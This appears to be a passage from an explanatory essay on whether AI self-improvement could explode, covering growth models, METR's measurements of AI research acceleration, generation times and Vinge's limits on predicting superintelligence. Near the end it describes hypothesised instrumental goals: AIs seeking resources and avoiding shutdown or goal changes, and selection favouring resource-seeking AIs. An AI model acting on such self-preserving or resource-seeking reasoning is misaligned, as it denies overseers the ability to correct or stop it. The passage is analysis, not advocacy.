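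The best reply is that a successful loop makes research harder but also supplies more research effort. Chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years despite that eighteenfold fall in research productivity, because the industry kept adding people and money. Over about 21 doublings, each one took only about 14% more research effort than the last. Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with decades of exponential growth. If each doubling of AI's ability increased research effort by more than the next doubling required, progress would speed up even as ideas became harder to find. The chip figures don't show whether AI meets that condition, which growth models try to estimate.

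Bottlenecks may be a more serious problem. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the last tenth, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Thorstad suspects that many parts of AI development are this hard to speed up. Someone has to mine the materials, build the factories and generate the power, and none of this will suddenly become thousands of times faster. A defender can reply that researchers could change the process. If large experiments are too slow, a better researcher might learn the same thing from small ones. This works only for some bottlenecks, though, because a plan that requires more chips still requires factories to make them.

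Physical limits weaken the argument less than they first appear to. Thorstad points out that transistors are already about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more tightly risks overheating, and new chip plants cost billions of dollars. Chalmers agrees that growth must end somewhere but sees little reason to think the limit is close to the human level. He also expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+. The limits on today's chips would matter most if the loop depended on better chips, and much less if better algorithms could produce much of the improvement.

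Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. If intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent since 1972, which is hard to believe.

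The answer depends partly on how intelligence is measured, because a linear gain on one scale can be an exponential gain on another. In chess, for example, a lead of 400 points on the standard Elo scale means that the stronger player should score about ten times as much as the weaker one, whatever their levels. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in that ratio against a fixed opponent. Chalmers noted that a proof that works on one scale of intelligence will fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. The argument therefore needs a scale on which 100 times the human score would be superintelligence, but nobody has such a scale.

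Thorstad invited defenders to supply a measure that grows exponentially, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, now has one. Its testers time skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks, then give the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The longest time horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

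This weakens Thorstad's point without establishing Chalmers's. The estimates are noisy. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives one model a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. The tasks have also tended to be tidier than real work. *Against the METR graph* (Witkin) lists differences that METR acknowledged in its original set, such as automatic scoring and the absence of other agents to cooperate or compete with. That fits Naam's finding that AI does worse on real work inside OpenAI than benchmarks suggest. Above all, companies were spending far more on computing power and staff during the same period, so the time horizon can show how much the models improved but not how much of that improvement came from earlier models.

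### What AI did for AI research in 2026

Testing whether gains compound would ideally mean holding computing power and staff fixed while several generations of AI each built the next, then checking whether the percentage gains shrank. Nobody has run that experiment. AI companies change their computing power, staff and AI systems at the same time, and outsiders see little of this.

The closest look so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR studied Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key staff. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's overall benchmark index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

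Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's conclusions. METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and thought that help from AI probably explained most of it. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, though its view of bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more data.

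Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, writing that the details would give others a roadmap for going faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of intelligence explosions who wrote that the report "is missing too much".

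Even if METR's estimate is exactly right, a doubling is as consistent with a feedback loop that is about to fade as with one that is about to accelerate. If AI could do half the work of research instantly and none of the other half, research would go twice as fast, but no faster until AI could do some of the other half.

Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported a much larger effect. They told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. The two figures are compatible if AI makes 55% of research work 12 times as fast and does not speed up the rest. But the staff may also have overestimated the effect. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions, and warned that people find it hard to judge such effects accurately.

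Researchers at OpenAI implied a much smaller benefit when the company asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a median answer of 40% of their team's headcount. If six people with agents can do the work of ten without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The two companies use different models and asked different questions, but a gap between 1.7 and 12 suggests that staff surveys can't measure the effect very precisely.

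Counting code doesn't settle the question either. In July 2026 METR analysed an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic. AI might have made coding at least 23 times faster while other work became the bottleneck, so the extra code was worth little, or it might have sped up coding by much less, with each extra piece of code worth more. Both explanations fit the rise, but they imply very different things about how much faster research can go.

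Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which more capable AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. An intelligence explosion requires the whole loop to be strong enough to accelerate progress without extra computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that a 10% gain in ability provides 20% more research labour. If a shortage of computing power for experiments means this labour adds only 8% to total effort, and the extra effort raises ability by only 5%, the gain has halved in one trip around the loop.

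Davidson thinks METR's evidence mainly strengthens the link between ability and labour. The doubling also rules out the strongest bottleneck views, on which faster labour would hardly have helped without more computing power. But a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later, and Davidson concludes that the evidence "could go either way". A new training method may also explain part of the faster progress, since it can speed up progress for a while even if AI does none of the research. Epoch AI found that an earlier speedup in AI capabilities seemed to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and warned that the speedup might not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

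Measurements of how much of the research AI can do alone don't settle the question either. OpenAI estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded in 79% of attempts at monitoring training runs but only 35% at launching them, and OpenAI still describes humans as central to the work. This is a large change in who does the work, but it would look the same if AI were taking over the easier research while the harder parts still limited how fast research progressed.

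One of those harder parts may be deciding what is worth measuring. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A model can't learn this kind of work just by practising against an automatic grader.

Another METR test came closer to measuring the loop of AI improving AI, although it used models that are now out of date. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how six AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% had cost about $2,500 in human work. Each AI model could spend up to $10,000 per run. The best, Opus 4.8, achieved a gain of about 1.5%, and two older models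 made no real progress. METR estimated that the models were better value than human work only up to a budget of $3,300 at most. Repeating the test with each new generation of models, from the same starting record and with the same budget, would begin to show whether the gains compound.

Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make AI progress two to three times faster even without an intelligence explosion, and doubts that society could cope with that.

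## Can self-improvement reach infinity by a definite date?

Self-improvement can reach infinity by a definite date in a mathematical model, but almost certainly not in reality. Infinitely many rounds of improvement can fit into a finite period only if the time each round takes shrinks toward zero, and real rounds take some minimum amount of time.

"Singularity" here has its strict mathematical sense, the only one in which it is a point in time. A model has a singularity in this sense if some quantity in it exceeds every finite value by a finite date. Researchers use such models without expecting infinite intelligence, because a curve that heads for infinity might still describe part of intelligence's growth well, just as an exponential curve describes the growth of a bacterial colony until food runs low.

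### How an equation can produce a date

A common model of self-improvement is

dA/dt = kAʳ

Here A is the AI's ability and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and r controls how strongly ability affects its own growth. Doubling A doubles the speed if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2.

When r = 1, the solution is ordinary exponential growth, A(t) = A₀eᵏᵗ, where A₀ is the starting ability. This is finite at every date. When r = 2, dividing both sides by A² and integrating gives 1/A₀ − 1/A = kt, which rearranges to

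A(t) = A₀ / (1 − kA₀t)

The denominator falls to zero at t = 1/(kA₀), so A goes to infinity there. The table shows both solutions for A₀ = 1 and k = 0.25, with time in years.

| Year | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 3.9 | 2.65 | 40 |
| 4 | 2.72 | Infinite |

After a year the two curves differ by only 4%, so noisy early data could easily fit both.

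Any r above 1 produces a date, although it may be a distant one. With the same k and A₀, ability reaches infinity after four years if r is 2, after 40 years if r is 1.1 and after 400 years if r is 1.01. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, give a version of this result that doesn't need the exact equation. If ability always rises at least as fast as kAʳ, for some r above 1, it reaches infinity no later than the equation predicts. They suggest estimating the exponent from benchmark scores, power use and other data that companies already track. But the result holds only if ability always rises at least that fast, and an exponent measured this year may not hold when AI is a million times more capable.

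### A predicted date that has passed

The best-known date from an equation of this kind was Friday, 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot derived it in *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper about world population. They fitted estimates covering roughly two thousand years to the formula

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the date in years. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero 87% of the way through 2026, which is in mid-November. This formula is a solution of the equation above with r at about 2.01, so the percentage growth rate rises almost in proportion to the population.

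| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

The prediction fails even with the margin of about five and a half years that von Foerster and colleagues gave their date. Using the latest date in that margin and leaving the rest of the formula unchanged still gives a world population of nearly 29 billion at the start of 2026.

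The formula requires the percentage growth rate to keep rising, but the actual rate peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. Comparing only the totals would not have revealed this change for about thirty years, because the population stayed above the formula's prediction until the mid-1990s.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer modelled the long acceleration as a feedback loop, in which more people had more ideas and better technology could support more people. As Ord notes, Kremer's equations also reach infinity in finite time. The loop broke when better technology stopped producing more people. As countries grew richer, fewer children died, women got more education and better access to contraception, and families became smaller. Population growth stopped accelerating without reaching a physical limit.

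AI could close this loop again, because the number of AI copies doesn't depend on how many children people have. A company that makes its AI software twice as efficient can run twice as many copies on the same chips.

### Where r comes from

To put a number on r, researchers usually start from a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

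L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. λ reflects how much they get in one another's way. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 74%. β reflects how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. With a fixed number of researchers and any β above zero, growth is slower than exponential.

Once AI does all the research, the number of researchers is no longer fixed. Ord explains the step that recent models take. Let A be the efficiency of the AI software and C the available computing power, so that the amount of AI labour is C × A. Putting CA in place of L gives

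dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, this equation reduces to the first, with r = 1 + λ − β, so the model reaches infinity by a definite date whenever λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.8, for example, this happens when β is 0.5 (r = 1.3) but not when β is 1 (r = 0.8). When r = 1, the same percentage gain keeps recurring, which roughly matches Chalmers's proportionality thesis.

Most researchers report the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort and which is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. A ratio of 1.2 means that efficiency doubles 1.2 times for every doubling of cumulative research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) adds a new estimate to earlier ones by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

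| Estimate | What it measures | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Several areas of software | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
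| Tadepalli (2026) | Efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend below it. The six measurements are not all independent, since two use computer vision and Davidson worked on two. Ho and Whitfill themselves warn in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the available measures of research inputs and outputs are very imperfect.

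Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate what such numbers would mean if AI did all the research. They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is 1.39. They start with software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months. Each further doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months AI would be improving ten times as fast as today.

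The same series reaches infinity at about month 19, only two months later. Chan and colleagues don't believe this prediction. They point out that people or machines must solve some problems in sequence and that hardware speed is limited, so the model must fail before month 19.

The λ of 1.40 is also suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, as if they never duplicated one another's work and each made the others better. More probably, computing power was growing at the same time and some of its effect was attributed to researchers. Chan and colleagues accept that this could bias the returns upwards, but they list reasons why the true figure might be higher, such as improvements made after a model's initial training, which most estimates leave out. If λ were 1 and the ratio λ/β stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take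 nearly two years instead of 17 months.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add two feedback loops to the one in software. Progress in one area of research helps research in others, and higher economic output pays for more research. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research while automating just 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. The combined loops could therefore produce an explosion even if returns in software were somewhat too low to produce one alone.

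### What a single exponent leaves out

These models add up research labour as if enough weak researchers could replace an excellent one. Tadepalli points out that this oddly implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, meaning how much research a unit of computing power produces on tasks AI can already do, from capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed supply of AI labour has to cover more tasks. An explosion requires returns above 1 on both measures.

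The best estimate of the return on research is 3.45 for capability, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22, but only 1.07 for efficiency. A return of 1.07 means that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the twofold gain needed to sustain the next doubling. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and in 49% of them both returns were above 1. Every explosion in this model ends in infinity, so 49% is also the share of runs with a mathematical singularity. Tadepalli says that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from the past. The largest unknown is how fast efficiency is improving, and knowing that rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result.

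The simulations leave out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that the prospect of an explosion through software alone depends heavily on whether extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. If the two are good substitutes, such an explosion is possible. If they are poor substitutes, it requires ideas to become so much easier to find as technology advances that a constant number of human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI. Since ideas have generally become harder to find, poor substitution would almost rule out a software-only explosion.

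The evidence is mixed. Chan and colleagues say the limited data point to no explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, the shortage matters much less.

### Faster than exponential without a date

With the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, all growth that is faster than exponential ends in infinity. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of equation. Suppose that the speed of improvement is some other function of ability, f(A). Gaining a small amount dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and adding up these times all the way to infinity gives

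t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If f(A) is always positive, A reaches infinity at t* if and only if this integral is finite. Ord calls this the blow-up condition.

The function f(A) = A log A fails the condition, even though it makes A grow faster than any exponential. If f(A) is proportional to A² and the first doubling takes 24 months, the next ones take 12, 6 and 3 months, and the endless series adds up to 48 months. With f(A) proportional to A log A, the nth doubling takes roughly 24/n months, so the times shrink more slowly, to 12, 8, 6 and 4.8 months, and their sum has no finite limit. The 83rd doubling ends after about ten years, when A has risen by a factor of nearly 10²⁵, and the 12,367th ends after about twenty.

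According to Ord, Ray Kurzweil preferred this equation because it avoids infinity. Kurzweil is the person most closely associated with the singularity, but he rejected its strict sense because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. The equation would fit if, for example, AI researchers learned a little from one another, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of the total number of researchers.

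Ord concedes that A log A is a narrow special case. Raising the logarithm to the power 1.1 is enough to make growth reach infinity in a finite time, and slightly stronger diminishing returns could stop growth from being faster than exponential. The case for growth that does not reach infinity by a definite date becomes much stronger when the model includes the time each generation takes.

### Why generation time decides the matter

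The equations so far assume that every improvement starts helping with the next one immediately. In practice, a company has to finish a better system before using it to build the next one. The time from one system to the next, called the generation time, might be months or years.

Suppose ability starts at 1 and each generation adds the square of current ability. If a generation takes a year, the yearly scores are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The continuous version, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity at the end of the first year, when the yearly version has only reached 2. The yearly version is finite on every date, however large the gains, because it is the sum of a finite number of finite gains.

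Shorter generations can. Ord proves that, in a model with separate generations, ability reaches infinity by a finite date if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times, added together without end, have a finite total.
- The gains in ability, added together without end, exceed every finite total.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many generations finish before any given date, so their gains add up to a finite amount. If the gains have a finite total, ability never rises above its starting level plus that total. If the times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many generations finish by some finite date, and their combined gains carry ability past every level.

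Greatly exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other. If the nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies ability by 2 to the power of its current ability, ability rises extremely fast but never reaches infinity, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... has no finite total. Now suppose the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is slightly shorter, and adds only 1/n to ability. These times add up to about a century, so ability reaches infinity by then.

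In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the speed explosion that Chalmers later used as an example, in which AI researchers run on the computers they improve. The doublings in speed take 24, 12, 6 months and so on, so the speed reaches infinity at month 48. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the speed doesn't have to double each time. If the nth generation of computers is n² times as fast as the first, the generations take 24, 6, 2.7, 1.5 months and so on, for a total of 39.5 months. If it is only n times as fast, the total grows without limit, so there is no date by which the speed reaches infinity.

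Solomonoff's series stops working if there is a minimum generation time, even a very short one. The table adds a minimum of one month.

| Doubling | Speed of computers | Month reached, no minimum | Month reached, one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 24 | 24 |
| 2nd | 4 | 36 | 36 |
| 5th | 32 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| 6th | 64 | 47.25 | 47.5 |
| 10th | 1,024 | 47.95 | 51.5 |
| 20th | 1,048,576 | 47.99995 | 61.5 |
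| Endless series | Infinite | 48 | Never |

With the minimum, computers are 64 times as fast at month 48 and double in speed every month after that. This is ordinary exponential growth, although a factor of 4,096 a year would be far beyond anything the computer industry has achieved. Without the minimum, the AI researchers would have to design, build and install the 20th generation of computers in about two minutes.

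Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the machines that print the finest chips takes decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but this leaves the model unchanged, so the gains would probably run out quickly. Training runs alone can last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Companies may avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained.

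Adding researchers doesn't always speed up progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, imagines trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and repeat the process. AI research has the same difficulty, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

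Trammell therefore adds the technology for dividing up and coordinating research to the usual model. If this technology improves as fast as the supply of AI labour, the explosion goes ahead as before. If it improves more slowly but still faster than AI technology as a whole, the explosion is slower. If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising. So even λ/β well above 1 wouldn't guarantee a singularity. Trammell says hardly anyone has studied how fast this technology is improving, and suggests giving ever larger teams of AI agents the same research problem to see when extra agents stop helping.

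Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. In the yearly example above, ability doubles in ever shorter times on average, but each generation still takes a year, so ability never becomes infinite. The doubling time of METR's time horizon has fallen from about seven months to 3.6 months, which shows faster growth but is not evidence of a mathematical singularity. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

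This also limits the test that Jafari and colleagues propose. Suppose that ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. This growth is faster than exponential, but if the pattern continues, ability stays finite at every date. An exponent above 1 in this year's data is some evidence for an explosion. But Ord shows that whether ability reaches infinity depends on the whole future of the process, so no measurement over a limited period can settle the question.

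### Ceilings and phases

Generations that kept getting shorter still wouldn't lead to infinity if there were a ceiling on ability. Ord lists several possible ceilings:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn some facts, and couldn't predict every chaotic system.
- **Resources.** The solar system has one star, and spreading to others would be slow.
- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
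- **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may be far below the best use of the same computing power.
- **Training data.** Some knowledge isn't written down anywhere, so a very intelligent system might still lack the skills that depend on it.
- **The starting point.** Flaws in the first AI might stop the process before it reached any of the other ceilings.

These ceilings could be at very different heights. An explosion that stopped at the best possible neural network would produce a different AI from one that reached the limits of physics. People who assume that every explosion ends in near-omniscience overlook this difference.

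Ord combines a minimum generation time with a ceiling on ability to sketch a plausible course for an explosion. Growth is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, generation times fall and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, ability approaches its ceiling and levels off. Solomonoff's series with a one-month minimum goes through the second and third phases, moving from one to the other after about 46 months.

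On this account, a model that predicts infinite ability could be accurate for a few years and then fail. Its predicted growth rate would be wrong first, possibly long before ability came near its ceiling. The lack of a definite date for reaching infinity wouldn't make the process safe or slow, though. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, without any further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

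### How the choice of scale matters

As with chess ratings, the same progress in AI can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. Whether growth is faster than exponential also depends on the scale. For example, if A grows as the exponential of an exponential, its logarithm grows only exponentially.

A mathematical singularity remains after this change of scale, because if A passes every finite number by a certain date, so does its logarithm. In Solomonoff's series, the speed of computers goes 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, while its base-2 logarithm goes 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. Both reach infinity at month 48. Ord shows that this holds for any two measures if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too.

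Other pairs of measures don't behave this way, because one measure in the pair has a maximum. For example, Jafari and colleagues propose a scale that measures how far an AI's errors have fallen towards the lowest possible level on a fixed set of tasks. The score can't rise once errors reach that level, so ability on this scale can't go to infinity, whatever exponent anyone measures along the way.

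Conversely, the time horizon could go to infinity while ability stays finite. Suppose an AI has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of work. If it makes one every ten hours on average, it completes about 90% of one-hour tasks, and its time horizon is about seven hours. If it makes one every thousand hours, it completes 99.9% of one-hour tasks, and its time horizon is about 693 hours. If it never makes one, its success rate on one-hour tasks rises by only a tenth of a percentage point, to 100%, but its time horizon becomes infinite.

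Ord compares this to a singularity in an early description of black holes, which physicists later traced to their choice of coordinates. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in METR's tests. But it might still be worse than people at learning from a few examples or having original ideas, and another AI might be able to do much harder work.

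## Can anyone foresee what happens after superintelligence?

People can probably foresee some broad features of a world with superintelligence, such as competition for energy and computers, but not the particular plans or inventions of minds far more intelligent than their own. How much they can foresee depends mainly on whether they know what those minds want.

Growth models don't help much here because at best they predict how fast ability will rise, not what a more capable mind would do with it. Vinge's event horizon concerns what such minds would do, so it could exist even if ability levelled off far short of infinity.

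### Vinge's argument

In 1966 Vinge published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee with human-level intelligence. The important sequel would have been about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried to write something similar, the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a website about AI alignment (the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend), quotes the lesson Vinge drew from this, that extrapolation breaks down whenever people imagine intelligence greater than their own.

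The reasoning behind this can be written as a short argument:

1. After superintelligence arrives, minds far more intelligent than any human will make the decisions that shape events.
2. To predict what a mind will decide, one has to be at least as intelligent as that mind.
3. So people can't predict events after superintelligence arrives.

Vinge's 1993 essay doesn't state the premise about prediction, but the conclusion depends on it. The best support for the premise comes from chess. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. So someone who plays worse than Deep Blue can't predict them all.

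This holds only where perfect play is out of reach. In noughts and crosses a child can learn the best strategy, and no superintelligence could improve on it. It also holds only for people without enough time or equipment, because in principle someone could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person working through one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its computation.

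### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The conclusion still doesn't follow, because events include the outcomes of decisions as well as the decisions. Suppose an amateur has a 50% chance of guessing each of Deep Blue's moves. The chance of guessing all its moves in a 40-move game is about one in a trillion, but the amateur can be almost certain that Deep Blue will win.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is highly intelligent at chess if one can't predict his moves. Yudkowsky isn't a good enough player to tell Kasparov from an ordinary grandmaster. To guess either player's next move, he would choose the move that looked best to him, so he would make the same guess for both. His belief that Kasparov is better therefore changes his prediction of who will win, but not his prediction of any single move.

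Arbital's article on Vingean uncertainty shows that this extra knowledge is separate from the guesses about moves. In its example, you assign a probability to every legal move before each of Deep Blue's turns. A second program, RandomBlue, then picks its moves at random using your probabilities. Your predictions of the next move are identical for the two programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move you thought very unlikely is probably a good move whose strength you missed if Deep Blue makes it, but probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

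You know Deep Blue's goal and its ability to achieve it. A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* pointed out in a comment that predicting the result requires knowing that Kasparov is trying to win. In a version of chess where the aim is to lose all your pieces, a strong program's moves would be just as hard to guess, but you would predict a different final position. To predict the winner, you also need one player to be stronger than the other. If Deep Blue plays an exact copy of itself, knowing that both are trying to win doesn't tell you which one will.

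Vinge's argument therefore shows only that people couldn't predict a superintelligence's choices in detail. If its goal were known and it had no equal opponent, some events would be more predictable than they are now. The rules of chess set a player's goal, but nothing comparable sets the goal of a superintelligence.

Vinge's later statements are milder than the argument. In an email debate about his ideas (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), he claimed only that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Vinge (2005) describes what comes after the singularity as less predictable than what came before. Vinge (2010) says that people had learned nothing more about the world after the singularity since 1993, though they might know more about the period leading up to it.

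The economist Robin Hanson (1998) accepted the milder version and concluded that the real disagreement was about timing. Most thoughtful people would agree that they can't imagine what their descendants might become over a billion years of improving technology, but Vinge thought changes that large were likely within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

The difference between "unknowable" and "less understandable" matters in practice. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected to including unpredictability in the definition of the singularity, because if people could know nothing about what came afterwards, they would have no reason to try to steer it.

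### Economics and physical limits

Hanson, in another 1998 post, wrote that there is a "vast region of predictability" between a wind-up toy and an incomprehensible mind. He looks for conclusions that don't depend on following anyone's thoughts. In his book *The Age of Em*, he applies this method to an economy of brain emulations. If companies can cheaply copy the emulation of a skilled worker, competition among the copies pushes wages down towards the cost of running a copy. This assumes that the law allows copying and that markets stay competitive. Musgrave (2016), in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em [Review]*, thinks the book shows how much social science can contribute to understanding the future, but finds its details "(amply) debatable".

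Hanson also uses history to estimate how fast such an economy might grow. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) quotes his estimates that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years in the farming era and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth therefore sped up about 280-fold at the first transition and 60-fold at the second. A third speed-up of similar size would reduce the doubling time from 15 years to somewhere between three weeks and three months. Hanson suggests a doubling time of a month, or possibly a week. But two past transitions are very little evidence that a third would be similar.

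Vinge praised Hanson's economic analysis for its "spectacular insights" but added, in a comment that Hanson quotes, that "weirdness necessarily leaks" into the later part. This criticism is fair because economics usually assumes separate individuals who own things and trade. In his 1993 essay, Vinge expects superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit the problem. If two workers can temporarily become one, it is unclear how to count workers or what a wage is.

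A superintelligence would still need energy, and signals between its parts couldn't travel faster than light. Physical limits like these help rule out some futures, but they leave a huge range possible.

### Goals that many minds would share

People might predict some of a superintelligence's behaviour without knowing its final goals. Bostrom argues that very different final goals lead to many of the same instrumental subgoals, which are useful for achieving something else. For example, more computers would help an AI whose goal is to cure diseases and one whose goal is to calculate digits of pi. Both would also have reasons to become more intelligent and to avoid being switched off or having their goals changed, since either event would make their current goals less likely to be achieved. Bostrom doesn't think that intelligence itself determines a mind's final goals, so the prediction covers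 only the subgoals.

Arbital gives the example of finding a giant alien machine. People might recognise metal pipes and superconducting cables as good ways to move fluids and electricity, even if they had no idea what the electricity was for. They could be more confident about the aliens' methods than about their aims.

However, a shared subgoal is only a reason to act, and other reasons can outweigh it. An AI whose only goal is to finish one small task has little use for extra power stations. An AI whose goals include obeying its operators might accept being switched off, even though this prevents it from doing anything else. The prediction is strongest for minds with ambitious, long-term goals and few restrictions on how they pursue them. Even then, it is vague. We might expect such a mind to try to get more energy, but we can't tell whether it will build reactors, buy a power company or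 persuade a government to supply it.

Hutter reaches a similar prediction without assuming that most minds start out wanting resources. He imagines a society of many AIs that compete for limited computing power. AIs that try to get more of it will tend to succeed and spread, while the others die out. Through this natural selection, most AIs will soon want resources, even if only a few did at first and whatever goals their designers chose.

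Selection requires a population of separate competitors, though. Hutter concedes that a single mind, or a society under tight central control, could turn out quite differently. Selection might also take a long time, or favour cooperation if fighting harms both sides more than it benefits them. Hutter's example is modern countries, which have mostly replaced war with economic competition because modern weapons make most wars a loss for everyone.

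### Understanding superhuman minds once they exist

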